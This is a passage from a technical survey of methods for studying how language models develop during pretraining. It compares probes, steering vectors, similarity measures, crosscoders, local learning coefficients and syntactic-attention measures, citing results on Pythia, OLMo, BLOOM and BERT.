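The location was therefore easy to read long before the model could report it. The probe's success is weak evidence of introspection, because even a random network passes the disturbance on. In three other untrained networks, after injection at layer 6 with a vector eight times the typical length, a probe just after the list scored 31.5%, and one 256 tokens later scored 21.5%. Without an injection, the scores were 11.5% and 10.9%. Blocking attention to the altered sentence removed all trace of the signal from later tokens, so attention carries it. But what happens in a random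 network doesn't fully explain the probe's success, because with a vector of typical length, its accuracy rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens.

The comparison also favours the probe, which trained on 288 labelled trials while the model had none. The early model may not have understood the question. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful control for this. Ten checkpoints from the 32B model's first pretraining stage had to identify which of two sentences had been disturbed. Accuracy stayed around chance for most of the stage and rose only in the last checkpoints. Much earlier checkpoints could already say which of two undisturbed sentences was about a given topic, so the models could answer two-choice questions before they could locate a disturbance. This doesn't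 show that they understood what a disturbed sentence was.

The results here also depended on how the answer was read. When the disturbance was weak, the finished Olmo 3.1 32B scored below chance because it often answered "neither". Fornasiere and colleagues also compared the model's scores for just the two options, which avoids this problem.

The result also depends on where the disturbance enters the network. When it was injected at layer 6, the released base model's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the probe's to 83.1%. Rubin and colleagues chose the first-layer setting after looking at the results, because the base model answered best there. If they had tested only layer 6, they might have found a much larger gap in the finished model.

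### When steering begins to work

Steering can also show when a concept becomes usable during training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, followed a 7B model, Crystal, through pretraining. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on conversations, since a base model rarely replies sensibly, and then built a vector for each of six emotions:

1. Run pairs of prompts through the model, one describing a situation that evokes the emotion and one that evokes a different emotion.
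2. Subtract the second last-token activation from the first in each pair.
3. Take the direction in which these differences vary most.

They added 40 times this vector to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the replies expressed the emotion. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and more weakly.

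Linear separability developed on a similar schedule. She et al. measured it with the Intervention Detector (ID) score, the inner product of a test prompt's activation and the concept vector. For anger, the scores looked like noise before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers after 68%. They also steered models towards correct answers on four question-answering datasets. The table compares when steering began to help with when the score jumped most between neighbouring layers.

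| Dataset | Steering begins to help | Largest jump in ID score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 65% of training | 63% |
| RACE | 90% | 93% |
| ARC Easy | 98% | 100% |
| ARC Challenge | 99% | 99% |

The two columns agree closely, but they cover only four datasets, and on two of them steering began to help before the jump. The score is a raw inner product, so it can grow simply because activations grow. The steering strength was the same at every checkpoint, so its size relative to the activations may have changed during training. ChatGPT rated every reply against one from the finished chat model, which may have favoured later checkpoints.

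A stronger test would add the finished model's vector to each earlier checkpoint, and each checkpoint's vector to the finished model. This would show whether the vector or the model's response to it develops late. Qian and colleagues ran part of this test on Amber and found that a truthfulness vector from halfway through pretraining worked well on the finished chat model.

The link between readability and steering is clearer in finished models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied each model's output matrix to its intermediate activations and measured how well this separated the two sides of a concept. Across 24 concept families in five models, this measure correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91. It requires the concept to be readable by the model's own output layer, which is a stricter condition than being readable by a trained probe.

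During training, steering can begin to bring out an ability before or after prompting does. Crystal could express anger in response to a prompt before She et al. could steer it to do so. Park, Okawa and Lee (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) found the opposite in small generative models trained on synthetic data, where changing the internal activations brought out an ability before ordinary prompts could. Steering with a single vector is only one way of intervening, so its failure doesn't show that the ability is missing.

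#### Truth and the behaviour that needs it

Whether a property becomes decodable before, with or after a behaviour depends on which behaviour researchers compare it with. The small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained recalled facts long before a probe could decode truth, but recall doesn't require a signal for truth. Lowering confidence in the usual answer after a false statement does require one, and the transformers began to do this at about the same time as truth became decodable.

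The truth direction in the fully trained Llama 3 8B also affects its output. When Ravfogel and colleagues added the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements, the correct answer tended to become more likely, even after a series of false statements.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Random networks, raw-input baselines and Hewitt and Liang's control labels help show whether a probe computes the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a part-of-speech probe on the second layer of the language model ELMo was only about as accurate as one on a random representation, but its selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on control labels) was much higher. Testing probes on new wording and changed questions is another check. On a task about objects moved between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes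 mostly copied from the prompt. They identified an object's initial location in the prompt with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its final location with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29.

To test whether the information reaches the model's output, researchers should train the same kind of decoder on the output scores, using the same training examples and a separate cut-off. If this decoder matches the probe, the scores contain the information and the error comes from the model's final choice. If the probe still does better after this control and the previous ones, that is evidence of unused information, provided that both decoders have enough examples to learn from.

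**Does the model use what the probe reads?** Only an intervention can test this. One method, which *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes, removes the probe's directions from the activation:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. If removing them harms the model's answers more than removing the same number of random directions does, the model probably relied on them.

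Steering experiments need a similar random control, plus one that steers towards the correct answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight finished models towards the correct word, they repaired from 18% to 100% of failures. If steering towards the correct word repairs few failures, the probe's failure to repair them is weak evidence about the probe. Steering experiments also need a count of the correct answers that steering spoils. Steering towards the correct word spoiled none, while following the probe spoiled 3% to 36% of them, depending on the model.

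The directions that a probe uses can differ from those that drive the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler components. Removing features chosen partly by how they activated changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction.

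A property can also influence behaviour even when a probe can't decode it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's study of function vectors, which carry a task the model has inferred from examples in its prompt. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output although three decoders, including a two-layer probe, failed to decode the answer. Chance-level probe accuracy therefore doesn't rule out that the model is already using the information.

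## Representational similarity, crosscoders and learning coefficients

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled, so probe scores may all stay the same when a network changes in some other way during training. Several other methods don't start from labels. They can detect changes that nobody expected, but they are worse than probes at identifying what changed. Similarity measures compare the activations of two networks or checkpoints. Crosscoders split activations into features, which a person or another model then interprets. Learning coefficients estimate a model's complexity from the shape of its loss landscape.

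### Measuring similarity

Suppose a researcher runs the same text through two networks. Matrix X holds the activations of one, with a row for each token and a column for each position in the vector, and Y holds those of the other. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

after subtracting each column's average. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating one network's activations nor multiplying them all by a constant changes it. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), CKA amounts to comparing every principal component of X with every one of Y and giving more weight to the components that explain more variance.

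Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across tokens. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the final score is the average correlation. SVCCA, a common version, first drops the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the total variance. Stretching one direction tenfold changes CKA but leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

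Similarity scores can miss a change that a probe would detect. Let a, b and c be unrelated quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1. An early checkpoint has the activations (10a, b) and a later one has (10a, c). A probe for a property that depends on b goes from perfect accuracy to chance. But the CKA between the checkpoints is 10,000 / 10,001, or 0.9999, because a dominates the variance. Plain CCA averages correlations of 1 and 0 to give 0.5. SVCCA gives 1, because it keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and a alone explains 99.01%.

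The scores also depend on how much text the researcher uses. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the usual estimator of CKA can inflate similarity when there are few examples, and that an unbiased version corrects this. CCA finds a perfect correlation between almost any two sets of activations if the vectors have as many dimensions as there are tokens. Differences in architecture can also affect comparisons between model families. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA grouped networks by architecture, even though the networks had learned the same task.

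### Comparing a language model with taggers

Low similarity between two checkpoints shows that the activations changed, but not which property changed. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, addressed this by comparing a language model with networks that had each learned one known property. They trained the language model, a two-layer recurrent network, for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. The other networks were taggers that each predicted the next word's part of speech, its semantic tag, or its topic, meaning which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from. After each epoch, they measured the SVCCA similarity between the language model's layers and those of the finished taggers.

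To interpret the scores, they measured a ceiling and a floor. For the ceiling, they compared the model with a second language model that differed only in its starting weights, and similarity never rose much above 0.64. For the floor, they compared it with taggers trained on shuffled labels, which still resembled the language model somewhat because they read the same kind of text.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to settle and was below its shuffled-label baseline, though it rose over time. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then recovered. In the embedding layer, which gives each word its initial vector, similarity declined as the language model became more specialised. When the taggers labelled the current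 word instead of the next one, the language model was no longer consistently most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger.

Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary classifier probes. Because the scores stayed fairly flat throughout training, they concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. Later work suggests other reasons for the flat scores. Their probes had a hidden layer, and Liu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer score highly even on a random RoBERTa. Saphra and Lopez also took their first measurement after a full epoch of 227 million tokens. In MultiBERTs, part-of-speech probes were already close to their final score after 133 million tokens, so a similar rise could have ended before Saphra and Lopez began measuring.

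Their method took hours where the classifiers took days, because it uses the same tagger for every checkpoint. But the taggers need labels, and the main advantage of similarity measures is that they don't.

### How a crosscoder works

Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of features and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. A researcher could train one on each checkpoint, but would then have to match features across the dictionaries. *Learning to Read Out* calls this matching error-prone, because dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

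A crosscoder avoids the matching by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints at once. The researcher runs each token through every checkpoint c to get the activations a_c. The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths f, then uses f to rebuild each checkpoint's activations separately:

f = σ(Σ E_c a_c + b), summed over checkpoints

â_c = D_c f + b_c

E_c and D_c are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint c, b and b_c are constants, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

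Σ ‖a_c − â_c‖² + λ · Σ Ω(f_i · ‖d_i,c‖)

The first sum is the reconstruction error. In the second sum, d_i,c is the direction that feature i adds to checkpoint c's activations, the function Ω penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Since f is shared, a feature has the same index at every checkpoint, and only its direction and length can differ. The penalty shrinks ‖d_i,c‖ towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful, so the length measures how strongly the feature is present. If feature 500 has lengths of 0.02, 0.9 and 1.0 at three checkpoints, it formed between the first and the second. Finding this requires no labels, but someone still has to read the text that activates feature 500 to decide what it represents.

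### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Near step 1,000, a typical feature's direction also changed sharply, becoming almost perpendicular to its earlier direction, and after that it turned only gradually.

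The loss falls quickly before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often each token occurs and how often it follows each other token. During this period, the predictions came close to both frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value that a model using only those statistics could reach. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

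They also measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ (d̂_i · d_j)², summed over all features j

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others gets one dimension, and two equally long features that point the same way get half a dimension each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They suggest that features left over from the random weights are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

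Other evidence supports a reorganisation at this time, though not a clean boundary. *Learning to Read Out* applied a crosscoder to the readout matrix instead of to activations, so it needed only the weights. The readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training in Pythia (roughly steps 570 to 1,570) and within the first few percent in OLMo 2 7B. But probes could already read subject number from Pythia-6.9B at step 512, before most crosscoder features had formed. Ge and colleagues also used no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ends at step 1,430, so the learning-rate schedule may help set the timing.

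The same work on the readout shows how much such dates can depend on training settings. It compared pretrained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the gap between what probes could decode and what the model's answers showed closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

#### Simple features first

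After the turning point, simpler features tended to form earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the step at which it peaked was 0.31, so rated complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

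Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints fall before step 10,000, and a feature that formed at step 1,000 could be present in at most 21 of the 32, or 66%. Features that formed then and lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints therefore lasted almost to the end of training.

Ge and colleagues used probes to check whether a feature's length tracks its presence. For each feature in a smaller crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict from the activations whether the feature was active. The correlation between probe loss and feature length averaged −0.87, so longer features tended to be easier to decode. This supports using length as a measure of presence, but only for features that the crosscoder had already found.

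### Features that matter for grammar

A feature can be strong without affecting what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut designed the method in *Crosscoding Through Time* to measure a feature's effect on the model's behavior. In 1B-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, they first used similarity between checkpoints and accuracy on subject-verb agreement to find points where the model changed. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. They then trained crosscoders on two or three of the checkpoints they found at a time to identify the changes.

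To measure a feature's importance, they estimate what happens if it is set to zero:

effect = m(feature off) − m(feature on), where m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A positive effect means the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) of a feature at one checkpoint is the size of its effect there divided by the sum of its effect sizes at all the checkpoints compared. The table shows RelIE for some features of Pythia-1B.

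| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| multi-word nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
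| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Several of the broader grammatical features gain influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, while accuracy hardly changes. A probe for grammatical number could have stayed near its maximum accuracy throughout.

Because RelIE uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks equally important at both. RelIE is also an estimate based on gradients, so Bayazit and colleagues checked it by switching off the ten most important features one at a time. In one agreement test on Pythia-1B, comparing the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE and 0.32 with a measure based on feature length. The length measure did much better than that in most other comparisons, and slightly better than RelIE in a few for OLMo.

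The crosscoder also reconstructs later checkpoints less accurately. Replacing Pythia-1B's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The dictionary therefore misses more of what the finished model uses than of what the earlier checkpoints use, and a feature it misses can't be counted as new or persistent.

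#### Features that merge across languages

The BLOOM crosscoder covered checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. At 6 billion, many features responded to only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English, and the features shared across languages mostly detected punctuation. Later checkpoints relied on more shared features, including one for the concept of a boss ("chief", "jefe", "chefe") and one for adjectives followed by prepositions.

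Bayazit and colleagues then counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was clearly higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared responded to punctuation or parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that more complex agreement may keep these languages separate, since a Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object. The languages also differ in script and amount of training text, so the experiment can't show that grammar is the cause.

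This agrees with Riemenschneider and Frank's results on shared neurons in BLOOM, and crosscoder features can also reveal sharing that neuron overlap misses.

#### Cost

Training a crosscoder on two checkpoints of a 1B model takes about 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and three checkpoints take about 12. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder had 98,304 features and covered 32 checkpoints. With vectors of 768 numbers, its encoders and decoders hold about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as Pythia-160M. A linear probe for one yes-or-no property has 769 weights per layer and checkpoint.

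### The local learning coefficient

Crosscoders usually use activations from one layer, whereas the local learning coefficient describes the whole model with a single number. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same predictions.

Let w\* be the weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε approaches zero,

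V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. The coefficient therefore sets how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the standard tightens.

Some losses with two weights make this concrete:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value. The region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
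- If the loss is w₁⁴, the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

In an ordinary quadratic bowl, each weight adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means that the loss surface is more degenerate, so the weights can change in more ways without hurting predictions and the model is effectively simpler. Curvature alone can't distinguish degrees of degeneracy, because a direction where the loss grows as w₁⁴ and a completely flat direction both have zero curvature at the minimum.

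The theory also explains why a model might move to a more complex solution as it receives more data. For n examples, the preferred region of weights is roughly the one that minimises n · loss + λ · log n. This trade-off resembles codelength, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to encode the labels. With few examples, a simple solution with a higher loss can be preferred, but as n grows the loss term dominates, and a more complex solution with a lower loss may suddenly replace it. This result is about Bayesian statistics, and its connection to ordinary neural network training is still an analogy.

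#### Estimating it

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that samples weights near the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ · [average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w\*]

The samples come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖²)

where β controls how strongly the loss guides the sampler and γ how strongly it is pulled back towards w\*. In practice, the sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes small gradient steps with random noise added. If low-loss weights are plentiful nearby, it finds them easily and the average loss barely rises. For example, if nβ is 1,000 and the loss rises from 2.00 to an average of 2.05, the estimate is 50.

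The definition of the learning coefficient assumes a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. If the sampler then escapes to a lower loss, the estimate becomes too small or even negative. A larger γ prevents this but also limits how much of the loss surface the sampler explores. Estimates from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only when the settings suit all of them. Researchers can test a sampler on models whose exact coefficient they can calculate, and *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for this, but no such check exists for language models.

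The method needs no labels, but it requires many gradient steps through the entire model at every checkpoint. A probe needs only one forward pass over its examples and a small classifier trained on the resulting activations.

#### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve, treated each plateau as a boundary between stages, and looked for other changes within each stage.

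| Steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | predictions come to match how often one token follows another |
| 900 to 6,500 | the model learns common phrases and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| after 17,000 | no significant change |

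The order matches what Ge and colleagues found in Pythia with a quite different method, where word statistics came first, then previous-token features, then induction. The learning coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 instead of rising steadily, which suggests that the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were forming.

A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. Its learning coefficient fell late in training, as many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. In the same period, the model got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, which the loss on typical inputs alone would not show.

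These results are promising, but the matching is weaker evidence than it looks. Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries first, then searched many measurements for something that changed in each stage, and found no match for the last stage of each model. Similar stages did appear in runs with other seeds. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, has a more cautious title, with "and" in place of "Drives", and calls the evidence for the link "suggestive". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have so far matched such transitions to known events only after training and have not predicted one in advance.

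Later work has mainly refined the measure. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate coefficients for individual attention heads, again in a two-layer model, and used them to follow how the heads specialised. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated coefficients for transformer language models using a sampler that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Better samplers make larger models more practical to study, but the evidence that plateaus mark meaningful stages still comes from very small ones.

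### Syntactic attention in BERT

Researchers who already suspect a particular mechanism can measure it directly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that link each word to its grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. They trained BERT-base from three seeds with nearly the same recipe as MultiBERTs.

For each attention head, their measure predicts that a word's grammatical parent is the word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. They kept the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counted how many parents the chosen heads got right. This is a kind of probe, but it has no trained weights and tests one specific mechanism.

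To date a sudden change in a score f, they looked for the sharpest bend, the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If the scores at three successive checkpoints are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.45, the score rises by 0.01 and then by 0.24, so the bend at the middle checkpoint is 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.23. This definition needs no threshold, unlike the definitions of onset used in probing.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention measure spiked at the start of the drop and BLiMP accuracy began to rise faster soon afterwards, so the internal structure came before the grammatical behaviour. A rough measure of the complexity of the activations had been falling and rose briefly between the two events. The probes on MultiBERTs showed nothing this abrupt, and the published MultiBERTs checkpoints alone are too sparse to show the start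 of the change.

#### Testing the order by intervention

Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammatical behaviour depends on syntactic attention by adding a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the other two scores.

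| Pretraining | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reward for syntactic attention | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalty until step 3,000 only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty in place throughout training, neither the spike in attention nor the jump in BLiMP clearly appeared. This is much stronger evidence that the jump depends on the spike than their order alone. Finished models would have suggested no dependence, because syntactic attention didn't correlate with the models' abilities across ordinary runs with different seeds.

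More syntactic attention isn't always better, however. Rewarding it helped early in training and hurt later. Briefly suppressing it with a penalty gave a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think the model has a competing strategy, which it begins to learn around step 6,000 if it can't use syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty while the model was switching to that strategy gave the worst results, and lifting it later left the model unable to recover the usual spike in syntactic attention.

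They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is slightly too strong. The penalised model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 0.5, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also do harm simply because a word's grammatical neighbours are often the most informative words in the sentence. Penalising attention to equally informative words that aren't grammatically linked would show how much of the damage is specific to syntax.

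### The methods compared

The costs below are for each additional checkpoint, unless the table states otherwise.

| Method | Needs labels | Names the property | Detects unlabelled change | Shows causal use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | yes, chosen in advance | no | no, needs ablation or steering as well | low: a forward pass and a small classifier |
| CKA or SVCCA between checkpoints | no | no | yes, if it affects enough of the variance | no | low: a forward pass |
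| SVCCA against taggers | yes, to train the taggers | yes, chosen in advance | no | no | low once the taggers exist |
| Crosscoder | no, except to rank features by task | yes, after someone interprets the features | yes, within the layer it reads | yes, if researchers switch features off | high: about 6 GPU-hours for two checkpoints of a 1B model |
| Local learning coefficient | no | no | yes, if it changes the loss surface enough | no | high: many gradient steps through the whole model |
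| Syntactic attention measure | yes, parsed sentences | yes, chosen in advance | no | yes, if researchers alter training | low to measure, but a new pretraining run for each intervention |
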